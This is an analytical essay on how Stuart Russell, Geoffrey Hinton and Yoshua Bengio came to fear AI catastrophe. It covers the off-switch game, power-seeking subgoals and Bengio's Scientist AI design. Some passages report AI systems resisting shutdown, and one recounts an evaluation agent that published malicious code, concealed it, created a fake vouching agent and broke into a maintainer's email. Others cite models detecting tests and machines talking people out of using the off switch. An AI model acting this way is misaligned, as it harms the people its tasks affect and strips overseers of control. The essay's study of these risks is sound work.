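Russell had worked on bounded rationality, the study of how to decide well with limited time and computing power. During his doctoral research in the 1980s, he noticed that perfect rationality, as AI researchers defined it, was impossible. He estimates that flying to a conference and giving a talk takes about 1.3 billion physical actions, and nobody can plan that many steps ahead. He concluded that the field had set itself the wrong goal, and later wrote a book on limited rationality with Eric Wefald. In his argument about fixed objectives, he again claims that the field has defined success wrongly.

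The other was inverse reinforcement learning, which he proposed in 1998. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a machine learns how to behave from a reward signal. In the inverse version, it observes behaviour and infers what reward would explain it. A domestic robot that sees someone get out of bed every morning, grind brown beans and then look happy should infer that the person values coffee. Russell developed early algorithms for this with Andrew Ng, who evidently did not come to share his fear. Ng later compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

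A robot that learns only by watching a person might come to want coffee itself, when it should learn to bring the person coffee. Russell and his Berkeley colleagues therefore treated the problem as a two-player game, which he now calls an assistance game. Both players get the same payoff, which is how well things go for the human. Only the human knows what that payoff depends on, so the human has a reason to teach the machine and the machine has a reason to ask questions.

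Russell developed a small example, the off-switch game, with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others at Berkeley. In the game, a machine has a possible action that is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

| Machine's choice | If the action is worth +10 | If the action is worth −20 | Expected value |
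|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to the human | +10 (human allows it) | 0 (human switches it off) | 6 |

Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. Deferring yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human blocks the action whenever it would do harm. The machine leaves the switch alone because the human's decision carries information the machine lacks. In general, if $U$ is the unknown value of the action, deferring is worth $E[\max(U,0)]$, which is never less than $\max(E[U],0)$, the value of the better option between acting and switching off.

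That result assumes that the machine's payoff is the same as the human's, that the human knows what the action is worth and chooses accordingly, and that asking the human doesn't reduce the payoff. It also assumes there is only one human, so nobody disagrees about the action's value.

Critics have focused on what happens as the machine learns more. If its confidence that the action is good rises from 60% to 99%, deferring is worth 9.9 and acting at once is worth 9.7. The machine will then go ahead without asking if the delay reduces the payoff by more than 0.2, and at full certainty it has no incentive to ask. Human error makes this worse. At 60% confidence, the machine should still defer unless the human chooses wrongly more than about 43% of the time. At 95% confidence, an error rate of one in ten makes deferring worth 8.45, slightly less than the 8.5 from acting at once.

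Russell's reply on certainty, which he gave to Pocketmags, is that the machine's uncertainty about human objectives is permanent, partly because people aren't born with fixed objectives. This helps less than it seems to, because a machine could remain unsure about much of what someone wants and still be sure about the one action that the person is trying to stop. If it is right to be sure, overruling the person does no harm by that person's own standards. The danger is a machine that is sure but wrong because its designers gave it a bad model of what people might want. In that case, the off switch fails when people need it. Russell's slides propose starting from a broad range of possible human payoffs, which makes such a mistake less likely but doesn't rule it out.

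Russell concedes that people err. The same slides list human irrationality, inconsistency and weakness of will among the obvious difficulties, but also cite the vast record of human behaviour from which machines could learn. His project for the Future of Life Institute aimed at machines that take human limitations into account when they infer what people want. That should improve their inferences, but it also gives them grounds for overruling people. Sometimes they should, as when a toddler presses a button that would stop a self-driving car on the motorway. The game shows that uncertainty can give a machine a reason to accept correction that a fixed objective doesn't, but it doesn't establish the guarantee Russell described to de Quetteville, that such software "will allow itself to be switched off".

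### From redesigning AI to restraining it

*Human Compatible* won over Judea Pearl, another eminent AI researcher, and Bengio counts it as a turning point. In the book, Russell considered it quite unlikely that AI would reach its long-term goal within the next few years, and he mainly wanted researchers to rebuild the field's foundations. In 2014 he had called regulating basic research misguided. His position has hardened a good deal since.

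In pre-trial testimony on 2 December 2025, for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Russell said that people would reasonably accept an extinction risk from AI of about 1 in 100 million a year. Leading experts and company heads were giving figures of around 25%, according to the extracts in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*. He said he didn't know where such estimates came from, and offered none of his own. He also said there was qualitative evidence of AI systems letting people die rather than be switched off. PC Gamer suggests he may have had in mind an experiment by Anthropic, among others. Such behaviour in a test fits his prediction, but it doesn't show that the systems got there by the reasoning he describes.

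At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he urged governments to step in. He said the heads of the big AI companies understood the danger but were locked in an arms race, and that it was a dereliction of duty for governments to let them "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" (The Jakarta Post, *AI arms race risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*, 2026). When the lawsuit came to trial that spring, he testified for Musk's side at $5,000 an hour, according to Jamaica Gleaner (2026), and told the court that the winner-take-all contest was a threat to humanity. He had been making the argument for more than twelve years by then, which weakens any suggestion that the fee motivated him.

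In a June opinion piece, he argued that unsafe AI systems could become cyber weapons before governments and liability rules caught up, according to a summary in AInauten's *Will it take a ‘Chernobyl-scale disaster’ for us to regulate AI?*. He has also backed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urges governments to agree on enforceable international limits by the end of 2026. In his statement for it, he repeats the line from his Beijing slides about making sure that the biggest event in human history isn't the last, but now assigns that task to the world powers.

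## Geoffrey Hinton: from research on low-power computing to public warnings

Russell's concern grew out of a question he had been asking since the 1980s. By 2015, Geoffrey Hinton was pessimistic about much the same question, but he thought the machines were at least 50 years away and continued his research.

That year he gave the keynote at an AI conference at the Royal Society in London. Bostrom also spoke there, and complained that people fell into two camps, those who thought the problem was probably hopeless and those who thought it would solve itself. Khatchadourian, who was profiling Bostrom, found the two men talking at the end of the day. Hinton expected AI to arrive "no sooner than 2070" and told Bostrom, "I am in the camp that is hopeless," apparently referring to the camps Bostrom had described.

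When Bostrom asked what he meant, Hinton said he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why, then, he was doing the research. Hinton replied that the prospect of discovery was too sweet, echoing Robert Oppenheimer's remark about the atomic bomb. Khatchadourian then asked whether people could control an AI. Hinton compared this to asking whether a child can control its parents. A baby can control its mother, he said, because biology has hardwired her to respond, but less intelligent things don't have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones.

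Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that he made almost the same point on a stage in Toronto in November 2026. His view of control was therefore largely in place by 2015, and in 2023 he mainly changed his estimate of when superintelligence would arrive. In the Nobel Prize organisation's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, recorded in December 2024, he says he had always assumed that superintelligence was far away and that worrying about it could wait.

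Hinton later said in Toronto, according to Field, that throughout his career he and his peers had assumed it would be good for neural networks to become smarter than people. That may be true of the early decades, but it doesn't fit what he told Bostrom in 2015.

### The research that changed the date

In 2022 Hinton was trying to make AI use less electricity. *Rage Against the Machine*, a December 2023 profile in Toronto Life, puts the human brain's consumption at about 12 watts and cites an estimate that OpenAI's ChatGPT used a gigawatt hour a day. That is an average of about 42 megawatts, as much as some 3.5 million brains use, though ChatGPT was serving far more people than that.

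Part of the power use comes from backpropagation, the learning method that Hinton helped to make standard. A neural network passes data through layers of artificial neurons and produces an answer. Backpropagation then works backwards from the error, calculating how much each connection contributed to it, and slightly adjusts the strength of every connection. The method requires knowing exactly what each layer computed on the way forward. Digital chips provide that exactness but use a lot of power.

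Analog chips can use far less power than digital ones because they let voltages and currents do the arithmetic directly. But no two analog chips behave quite alike, and nobody has an exact model of what a particular one is computing, which backpropagation requires. In November 2022 Hinton proposed an alternative, the Forward-Forward algorithm, which replaces the backward pass with a second forward one. Each layer learns by itself to respond strongly to real data and weakly to fake data. According to *Extending the Forward Forward Algorithm* (2023), a project that replicated some of his results, Hinton thought the algorithm was a more plausible model of how the brain learns and could run on low-power analog hardware.

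Analog hardware saved power but was less capable. Hinton explained why in the abstract for a lecture in Cambridge on 25 May 2023, reproduced in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023). Backpropagation copes with large networks much better than any method yet found for analog hardware. And what an analog chip learns can't be copied directly to another chip, because the connection strengths work only with the quirks of the original. Hinton calls such knowledge mortal because it dies with the hardware. A newer chip can acquire it only by imitating the older one's outputs, much as a student learns from a teacher, which is slow.

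Digital models don't have this problem. Suppose a connection has a strength of 0.50 in two copies of a model. Training on medical journals would raise it by 0.04 in one copy, and training on court judgments would lower it by 0.02 in the other. Both copies apply the average change, +0.01, which brings the connection to 0.51, and they update every other connection the same way. Each copy has now learned from text that only the other was trained on. Averaging works because the connection has the same function in both copies, whereas two brains or two analog chips have no matching connections to average.

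A rough calculation shows how much this matters. A model with a trillion connections, each stored as a 16-bit number, contains 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. Linguists who compared 17 languages found that speech conveys around 39 bits of information a second. Passing on the whole model at that rate would take

$$\frac{1.6\times 10^{13}\ \text{bits}}{39\ \text{bits per second}} \approx 4.1\times 10^{11}\ \text{seconds},$$

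or about 13,000 years of uninterrupted talking. A network link carrying 100 gigabits a second could transmit the same number of bits in under three minutes.

The comparison makes speech look a little less efficient than it is, because a teacher doesn't have to pass on every connection, and a sentence can convey a lot to someone who already knows the subject. But even if a student needed only a thousandth of the total, the lesson would take 13 years.

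Two days after the New York Times reported his departure from Google, Hinton also told a conference that AI models had far fewer connections than a person but knew a thousand times as much, according to Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. The brain is commonly estimated to have 100 trillion connections. If a large model has a trillion, Hinton's figure implies that each of them holds about 100,000 times as much knowledge as a connection in the brain. But "a thousand times" was an impression, and it covers only the sort of knowledge that people write down. Brains also use their connections to see and walk. And a child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of the words a model needs, which suggests that the brain is the better learner in at least one respect.

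He was also impressed by what the systems could do. ChatGPT could explain why the jokes he gave it were funny, and it could solve brain teasers. He told Toronto Life that this was "way more reasoning" than people had expected a few years earlier. Google, where he then worked, had published examples of its PaLM model explaining jokes in April 2022, before ChatGPT came out. The University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation* names both systems as examples of the digital intelligence that he thinks may have an advantage over people.

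Hinton told Toronto Life that for fifty years he had believed the brain would stay ahead for the foreseeable future, and then "I suddenly decided I was wrong." His reasoning has a gap, because although his brain-like algorithm did worse than backpropagation, the brain may use a better one that nobody has discovered. The argument about copying is much harder to dispute, since it depends only on the fact that people can't merge what they know, not on how brains learn.

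### From capability to danger

A machine could be far cleverer than people without harming them, so Hinton's argument also depends on what it would try to get. People have built-in motives, such as finding food and staying alive, and AI has none. But he told the conference that someone would sooner or later give AI the ability to set its own subgoals, and that it would quickly find that gaining more control is "a very good subgoal because it helps you achieve other goals".

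Hinton gave Toronto Life the example of a general who orders soldiers to defeat the other side and leaves them to decide when to aim and fire. People will give AI the same freedom, because it isn't much use if it has to ask about every step. Some companies were already letting AI systems acquire server space without a person's approval.

An off switch doesn't reassure Hinton, because a much smarter machine could talk the person at the switch out of using it. He asks people to imagine an adult in a world run by two-year-olds, who could take charge by promising free candy for everybody. In a lecture at Oxford in February 2024, which Nathan Gardels summarised for the magazine Noema, Hinton described another way machines could take control. If superintelligent systems compete with each other for resources, those that grab the most will become the smartest, so competition will favour the aggressive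 ones.

The first argument extends Russell's point about the off switch to control in general. Hinton's doubts in 2015 had rested on a simpler point, that there were few examples of the less intelligent controlling the more intelligent. That doesn't explain why a machine would seek control. The argument from subgoals does, but Omohundro and Bostrom had been making it for years. Hinton told an audience that the subgoal was "very obvious", the Canadian business site OBJ reported, and he may well have worked it out himself, but he may equally have picked it up from colleagues.

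Hinton's Toronto colleague David Duvenaud told Toronto Life about a danger that doesn't depend on AI having goals of its own. He said companies and armies that hand decisions to AI will outcompete those that don't, so people will gradually give up the important jobs and, with them, their power to change course.

### "It's merely predicting the next word"

Nick Frosst was Hinton's first employee at Google's AI laboratory in Toronto and later co-founded Cohere, which sells language models to businesses. He told Toronto Life that the technology is simple at its core, in that it takes in a sequence of words, does a lot of mathematics and puts out another sequence. In his view it only predicts the next word and doesn't think, and such models "don't have the potential to go rogue". He also thought that Hinton overestimated the speed of progress, and that talk of extinction made it hard to discuss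 anything else, such as jobs.

Hinton replied that calling a language model a collection of scavenged text is as stupid as saying that a person consists of bits of the animals they have eaten. Training breaks text down and builds something new from it, as digestion does with meat.

He gave a fuller answer in late 2025, in TMTPost's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*. Old autocomplete programs kept a table of how often phrases occurred, so they suggested "chips" after "fish and". A modern model instead turns each word into a large set of numerical features and learns how the features of different words interact. It can't reliably predict even the first word of a good answer to a question without understanding the question. Hinton also pointed out that a model trained only on lists of moves in a board game in effect learns a model of the board.

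This is a good answer to the claim that language models don't understand anything, but Frosst's conclusion was about whether they could go rogue. A system could understand every question and have no goals of its own. LeCun makes a similar objection about self-preservation. Hinton tends to present his claims about understanding and danger together. *Geoffrey Hinton discusses promise and perils of AI at Toronto Tech Week* (Kalvapalle, 2025) describes a lecture in which he argued both that language models understand language and that AI could threaten humanity's existence. He needs the argument about subgoals to get from the first claim to the second.

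Frosst's own claim has become less plausible since developers turned language models into agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. On stage with Hinton in Toronto, Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training models on people's ratings of their answers, described one case. During an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute in 2026, an agent running Anthropic's Claude model posted malicious code on a public site to complete a task. When the software's maintainer got in its way, the agent hid what it had done, created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user to vouch for the request, and broke into the maintainer's email. Nobody had asked it to do any of this. The agent treated a person as an obstacle to its task, much as Hinton had predicted, though its actions fell well short of an attempt to gain general control.

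The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus still rejects the picture of AI systems as beings. In June 2026 he wrote that researchers were creating "interactive fiction", trained to predict what actual beings would say (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*). His objection matters a good deal to whether AI can have experiences but less to whether it is dangerous, because a program that only imitates a scheming agent can still break into someone's email.

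### Leaving Google

Hinton told TMTPost that he had always planned to retire at 75, and he was 75 when he left Google. He didn't leave only to speak freely, but he timed his departure so that he could do so with the New York Times on 1 May 2023. He has also said that he doesn't think Google did anything wrong. Popular accounts say that he quit in alarm. Gardels describes him as defecting from Google after an "epiphany" over GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and Lichtenberg writes that he walked out and said he regretted his life's work.

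Hinton does not feel guilty about his work on AI. He distinguishes between doing something you know is wrong and realizing only later that it was a mistake, and he admits at most to the second. He thinks AI would have arrived a week or two later without him.

Hinton had begun talking about the danger while Google still employed him. *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote* transcribes part of an interview that CBS published on 25 March 2023. He said that until quite recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, but now thought it might take 20 years or less. When the interviewer asked how likely AI was to wipe out humanity, he laughed and said the chance was somewhere between nought and 100 per cent, but "not inconceivable". He mostly talked about politics, as he had with Bostrom, and said that Vladimir Putin would use autonomous weapons at once if he had them. Five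 weeks later, by his own account, he most wanted to explain the risk that superintelligent AI might take control.

Hinton's warning had an effect because he had changed sides. Jeff Clune, an AI researcher at the University of British Columbia, called it a "thunderclap". Within months, it brought Hinton more than a thousand interview requests, a dinner with the Canadian prime minister and a meeting with advisers in Downing Street. Some people around him would have preferred him to stay quiet, and Aaron Brindle, his media handler at Google, gently warned him that it might overshadow his other achievements. Hinton told Toronto Life that he didn't much care about his legacy, since nobody can take a good reputation with them when they die.

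### Who influenced him, and about what

At least two of Hinton's colleagues in Toronto were worried too. Duvenaud had begun to specialise in AI safety around 2021, when he feared that it would hurt his students' job prospects. The University of Toronto's *What happens when AI is smarter than us?* reports that Roger Grosse divides his time between the university and Anthropic, where he works on the alignment team. Grosse urged Hinton to speak up about his concerns, according to *Toronto Life*.

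That wording implies that Hinton already had concerns and that Grosse influenced his decision to go public, not his beliefs. But Grosse may have influenced both. According to a second-hand summary of one of Hinton's talks, he credited Grosse's work with convincing him that the risks from superintelligence were serious. If the summary is accurate, Grosse probably helped him move from expecting highly capable AI to seeing it as dangerous. Hinton's belief that digital intelligence would surpass biological intelligence came from his own research and from using the chatbots, and he had doubted that people could control a smarter machine since at least 2015.

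Grosse is also the nearest thing to a link with effective altruism in the story of how Hinton became worried. The link is indirect, through personal contact, because a job at Anthropic doesn't make someone an effective altruist, whatever the company's ties to the movement. Without the movement, Anthropic might not have existed in the same form and Grosse might have said nothing. But Hinton would still have been disappointed by his algorithm, seen a chatbot explain jokes and been due to retire. He had also answered CBS's question without the backing of a campaign. He would probably have spoken out anyway, though perhaps later or less forcefully.

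Bostrom's influence on Hinton is harder to assess. Hinton met him and apparently borrowed his terms, so he knew something of the argument eight years before he acted on it. Hearing it was clearly not enough to change what he did, but it may have prepared him to see the implications once he thought superhuman AI was close. Nothing he said in 2015 rules that out. When the Nobel interviewer asked what he would have done differently, Hinton said he wished he had worried sooner. He named Turing, not Bostrom, as a forerunner, and thought Turing had more or less implied that people would be finished once machines became smarter than them.

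In the same interview he said that he was very good at ignoring what other people say. He traced this partly to attending a Christian school, where, as the child of atheists, he decided that everyone else was wrong. This trait had helped him persist with neural networks when most of the field thought they were nonsense. It makes him unlikely to have adopted an opinion from a social movement, and it also helps explain why he could ignore other people's warnings for so long.

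Hinton's public contacts with people who work on catastrophic risk came after he had voiced his concern, so they cannot have caused it. CSER co-hosted the Cambridge lecture more than three weeks after he spoke to the New York Times. Christiano, who once worked with Dario Amodei on OpenAI's small safety team, joined Hinton on stage in 2026.

### Estimates and proposals since 2023

| Date | When AI might match or overtake people | How he described the danger | Source |
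|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | No sooner than 2070 | Little precedent for controlling something smarter | Khatchadourian |
| March 2023 | 20 years or less | Extinction "not inconceivable" | *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote* |
| Late 2023 | 5 to 20 years | No chance of keeping control if AI wants it | Toronto Life |
| December 2024 | 50% chance in 4 to 19 years | Nobody knows what will happen | *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* |
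| Mid-2026 | Within his own lifetime | 10–20% chance of extinction within 30 years | Lichtenberg |

The big change came before the end of 2023. A year later he had subtracted only a year from each end of his range. By October 2026 he was more urgent. He told the Guardian that people were "creating alien beings" and had only a couple of years to adapt (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). In early November he warned that AI could cause a large incident that year or the next, such as a temporary blackout of financial or power systems (Booth, 2026, *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton*).

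Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained in September 2026 that Hinton's 10–20% figure was not grounded in science. He has a point, since the figure doesn't come from a calculation. Hinton replied that he wasn't predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. His comparison gives a reason to take precautions even if the number is rough. But a person who stays off a bus loses little, whereas giving up AI would mean losing the medical advances that Hinton also expects from it.

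In 2023 Hinton had few remedies, and he wished the problem were like climate change, where one can at least tell people to stop burning carbon. That October he and 23 other experts called on the leading AI companies to spend a third of their research budgets on safety and ethics, and on governments to keep a register of large AI systems and protect whistleblowers. He also urged students to go into AI safety, and named Grosse, Duvenaud and his former student Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as examples, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk*.

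In August 2025 Hinton proposed giving AI "maternal instincts". Instead of trying to stay in charge of superintelligent machines, people would build machines that care about them as a mother cares about her baby. He told TMTPost later that year that he had held this view for only a few months. But he had used the example of a mother and baby since at least 2015, when he mentioned it to Khatchadourian as an exception to the rule that less intelligent beings don't control more intelligent ones. In the Nobel interview, he said it was the only good example he knew of such control.

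He argues that such a machine would keep its instincts even if it could rewrite its own code, because most mothers wouldn't switch theirs off if they could. If he is right, a machine whose instincts came out slightly wrong would keep those too. Its designers would have to get the instincts right before it became powerful, and Hinton has no method for doing so. He said in the Nobel interview that evolution had to put a lot of work into the bond between mother and baby, and told an audience in 2026 that hardly anyone was putting much effort into making AI care about people. He expects that if one of the machines did go wrong, only other AI mothers could restrain it.

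He has also changed his mind about slowing down. In May 2023 he thought stopping development might be rational, but that expecting it was naive because companies and countries were competing. In October 2026 he and Bengio joined about 400 scientists in calling for an international body to set containment standards for AI models capable of hacking. By November, according to Kennedy (2026) in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, he wanted to slow AI development. He was glad that Anthropic, Grosse's employer, was warning people about the dangers, but he wasn't convinced by its argument that it should press on in case China got there first.

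## Yoshua Bengio: eight years of hearing the argument before accepting it

Yoshua Bengio, at the University of Montreal, heard the argument for AI catastrophe more often than Geoffrey Hinton, who came across it now and then. A student Bengio supervised pressed it on him from about 2015, but he didn't accept it until 2023. He told journalists what he thought of it throughout that time, so his doubts are better documented than Hinton's.

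### The student and the mailing list

David Krueger took Hinton's online course in 2012 and concluded that deep learning might produce superintelligent AI within a few decades. He later told Canada's parliament that he went to Montreal already worried about human extinction, hoping the experts had good reasons not to be, and found that nobody was really thinking about it. He had become interested in AI in 2007, when he met a fellow undergraduate who admired Ray Kurzweil. He had also seen the case for an AI takeover in what he calls obscure corners of the internet. So his worry began with futurists and online writers rather than with effective altruism, which had no name in 2007.

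Krueger mostly kept quiet at first. Once, over drinks, a labmate asked what would happen after superhuman AI, and Krueger said he thought it would eat the earth. The others looked at him as if he were crazy. The group began to discuss the subject in earnest only after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014 and newspapers covered it. Krueger recalls Bengio saying that people had these fears because they read too much science fiction. Bengio went on Radio-Canada to play down the danger, and sent the broadcast to his group's mailing list with an article criticising an open letter from the Future of Life Institute. Krueger replied that he agreed more with the alarmists. The thread ran to 66 replies, 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio.

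In his first reply, Krueger quoted the research agenda that accompanied the letter, which Russell had helped to write. According to the passage he chose, a system that picks the best actions for its task will naturally avoid being switched off. Bengio therefore had the core of Russell's argument in his inbox four years before he read Russell's book. Krueger also linked to interviews with AI researchers on LessWrong's wiki, so the list received material from the rationalist community too.

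All this is one participant's recollection, about a decade later, of a dispute in which he thinks events have proved him right. He has published his own email in full but only paraphrases Bengio's. He most vividly remembers Bengio arguing that whales have bigger brains than people and aren't superintelligent, but that may not have been Bengio's strongest argument. In an autumn 2023 interview, Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are "Playing Dice with Humanity's Future"*, Bengio recalled that he first met the idea about a decade earlier, through Krueger among others, and didn't pay it much attention, though the eleven emails suggest he paid it some.

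### What Bengio said at the time

His public statements support Krueger on the main point. According to University Affairs' *'We haven't yet had an AI Hiroshima'* (2024), Bengio said in 2012 that a mouse's brain was infinitely more intelligent than any algorithm, and added, "But ask me again in 10 years." In early 2015, Popular Science consulted him and other researchers for *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) to show that experts weren't worried about superintelligence, though the magazine noted that he didn't rule out future danger.

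In *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, Knight (2016) asked Bengio about AI that improves itself and gets out of control. Bengio said nobody built AI that way. Machines learned slowly, from millions of examples, and only in specialised ways, and he used to think the field should be called "artificial stupidity". He did want people to discuss the consequences of AI, but he was more worried about military uses, manipulative advertising and lost jobs.

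In January 2017, Bengio attended the Future of Life Institute's conference at Asilomar. He said in *Yoshua Bengio Interview* (Conn, 2017) that he had really enjoyed the economists on the first day. In a comment the institute published with the conference's principles, he said that one of the greatest dangers was people using AI irresponsibly or for personal gain. A commenter on *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research* wrote that Bengio had been dismissive three years earlier and that the conference seemed to have changed his mind. Another commenter credited Krueger, who ran safety meetups at Mila, Bengio's institute.

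Bengio received a grant from Open Philanthropy, the EA movement's main funder. Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms* (2017) announced $2.4 million over four years for AI safety research. Bengio and his co-investigators were to receive $1.6 million of this, or $400,000 a year, which was as much as he said he could use. The funder hoped his students would talk to other people in the field, including its own advisers. It reported "significant overlap" between his views on AI safety and its own, although some of its advisers had reservations about his research plan.

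This money could have influenced him, since it arrived almost six years before he changed his mind, but his interviews make it unlikely that it did so directly. In Ford's *Yoshua Bengio*, a chapter in a 2018 book of conversations with AI researchers, he said he was not concerned about a runaway superintelligence, which was "science fiction as far as I'm concerned". He thought it was fine for some people to study the question, but he also thought such fears might distract from more pressing problems, such as killer robots and biased data. That view is compatible with taking a grant for safety research, and it probably explains much of the overlap that Open Philanthropy saw. In a November 2018 interview, excerpted in Slashdot's *Yoshua Bengio, a Grand Master of Modern AI*, he worried that AI would concentrate power in a few companies.

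He was still dismissive in March 2019. The New York Times' *He Helped Create A.I. Now, He Worries About 'Killer Robots.'* (2019) quotes him calling it "ridiculous" to imagine machines turning on their creators, because machines have no egos and are not slaves who want to be free. If that objection were sound, it would apply equally to a superintelligence built next year and one built in a century.

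### The winter of ChatGPT

In 2019 Bengio read Russell's *Human Compatible* before publication. He wrote in an August 2023 essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, that he had understood Russell's argument intellectually but had not digested what it meant for his own career. He still thought that AI research was on balance going well. Human-level AI seemed decades to centuries away and would probably look quite unlike the systems of the time, so it was hard to see how anyone could design safety measures for it. He kept trying to give neural networks what psychologists call system 2 abilities, meaning slow, deliberate reasoning.

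When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures. He found some, and concluded that it was still far from system 2. Within a month or two he was more impressed by what it got right. It had more or less mastered language, which neither he nor many others had expected, and its answers usually at least appeared to be reasoned. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was visibly better at reasoning, yet as far as he could tell OpenAI had not fundamentally changed the design and had mainly used more computing power and more or better data. Bengio had argued in his papers that such systems lacked ingredients they needed to reason, and he had been working for over two years on a training method that might supply them. If scale alone had got this far, and he or someone else might soon fill the remaining gap, his old estimate was wrong. He now put human-level AI 5 to 20 years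 away, with 90% confidence.

The old estimate is harder to pin down. The August essay gives it as decades to centuries. Bengio's *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, also from 2023, gives it as 20 to 100 years and describes the new range as a 95% interval for superhuman AI. But in June 2019 he told Takahashi (2019), in *Interview with Yoshua Bengio, Pioneer of AI*, that nobody could know, and that it could be ten years or a hundred. Taken literally, that means between 2029 and 2119, while the 2023 estimate means between 2028 and 2043. The earliest date hardly changed, but he no longer included the much later dates that had let him treat the problem as someone else's. An offhand remark is weak evidence, but it suggests that his uncertainty in 2019 was already wide enough to justify some precautions.

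Bengio half concedes this, since he doesn't claim that evidence alone changed his mind. In April 2026 he told Robert Wiblin on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, the EA careers project, that he had been "hiding behind the belief" that the danger was remote. He was working to make AI smarter and wanted to feel good about his work. He thinks reason is too weak to overcome a feeling like that without help from another feeling, which for him was love for his children. The August essay also mentions a grandson of 20 months. Turner gives a similar account in *Humanity faces a 'catastrophic' future if we don't regulate AI*, reporting that Bengio had known about the bad scenarios but assumed that people would figure something out.

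Wiblin was uneasy with this kind of explanation. He pointed out that critics similarly attribute the fears of people like him and Bengio to reading too much science fiction. According to Krueger, Bengio used to say the same thing. Bengio agreed that one has to answer the arguments one at a time, and said that he had looked for people who could reassure him but none of them did.

### What his own field supplied and what other people did

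Bengio told Obsolete that his change of mind was like "one plus one equals two". He had learned from Russell's book that nobody knew how to make a superhuman AI safe, and he saw from ChatGPT that one might arrive soon. He said that before reading the book, he might have answered that people would simply build the machines to do what they wanted.

The interviews he gave between 2016 and March 2019 fit this well. His reasons for not worrying were that AI didn't work like that, machines had no egos, and human-level AI was a long way off. Russell's argument about the off switch answers the second, because it doesn't require the machine to have an ego. After the book, Bengio's main remaining reason was that human-level AI was far away, and ChatGPT removed it. He has never set out the sequence in quite this form, and he may have read the book before or after he spoke to the New York Times. But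 it would explain how a book that changed nothing he did in 2019 could matter so much four years later.

Bengio based his new timeline on his own expertise. Few people were better placed to judge whether language models had begun to reason, and he judged this against his own published predictions. He has also linked his alarm to Turing. According to Research Money's *AI development is like speeding in a car*, Bengio said Turing thought that once machines mastered language, they would soon be dangerous and beyond control.

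Everything else came at least partly from other people. Russell supplied the argument about objectives. Krueger kept the subject under discussion in the laboratory for years, and he is one of 15 people whom Bengio thanks at the end of the August essay. Bengio credits Hinton's Cambridge lecture of May 2023 with the point that digital machines can share what they learn far faster than people can. He had already signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause by then, so the point strengthened a view he already held.

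Bengio told TIME in August 2023 that he and Hinton had reached the same or very similar conclusions "without talking to each other". Nobody else seems to have confirmed this, and the two have known each other's work since the 1980s. But the dates are consistent with it, since Bengio spoke out in March 2023, several weeks before Hinton left Google, and so wasn't reacting to Hinton's resignation. Their technical reasons also differ. Hinton had failed to make a brain-like algorithm compete with backpropagation, while Bengio had watched scale close a gap that he thought would take new ideas to close.

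Both men were reacting to the same chatbots after careers in the same small field, and both had younger colleagues who were already worried. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence that AI is dangerous than two independent discoveries would be. It is stronger evidence against the charge that a movement persuaded them, since ChatGPT was the most conspicuous thing they had in common that winter.

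### Why he fears agents

In the FAQ, Bengio broke the risk from deliberate misuse and loss of control into four questions:

- A: will a midsize company be able to afford to build superhuman AI within 10 years?
- B: if so, will someone deliberately tell it to do something catastrophic?
- C: if so, will someone instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example by giving it a strong drive to preserve itself?
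- D: if B or C happens, will existing defences protect people?

The overall probability of catastrophe is then roughly

$$P_A \times \big[1-(1-P_B)(1-P_C)\big] \times (1-P_D).$$

He invited experts to put in their own numbers and gave none himself. With invented figures of 50% for each of the first three and 80% for the defences, the result is 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.2, or 7.5%. If researchers then solved misalignment completely, $P_C$ would be zero and the risk would fall to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 5%. Two-thirds of the risk would remain, because people could still misuse a machine that does exactly what they tell it.

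Bengio's technical work is about question C. Like Russell, he thinks the danger comes from machines that pursue goals. He told Fortune in 2025 that machines much smarter than people would be dangerous if they had "preservation goals" of their own. He also explains how current systems might acquire such goals without anyone intending it. Developers first train a language model to imitate human writing, and the model may pick up human tendencies such as wanting to survive and protect friends. Then they reward it for answers that people like, which teaches it to get approval and not necessarily to be honest. Companies patch the bad behaviour they find, but Bengio told Wiblin that the best models can already detect when someone is testing them, which makes it hard to know whether a patch has worked.

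### Scientist AI

His alternative is a system that tries to explain the world and has no stake in what happens to it. Bengio and his co-authors set out the design in February 2025 and called it Scientist AI. It has two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the data and gives each a probability. An inference machine then answers questions by consulting all of the theories, weighted by how probable they are:

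$$P(\text{answer}\mid\text{question},\text{data})=\sum_{T}P(\text{answer}\mid\text{question},T)\,P(T\mid\text{data}).$$

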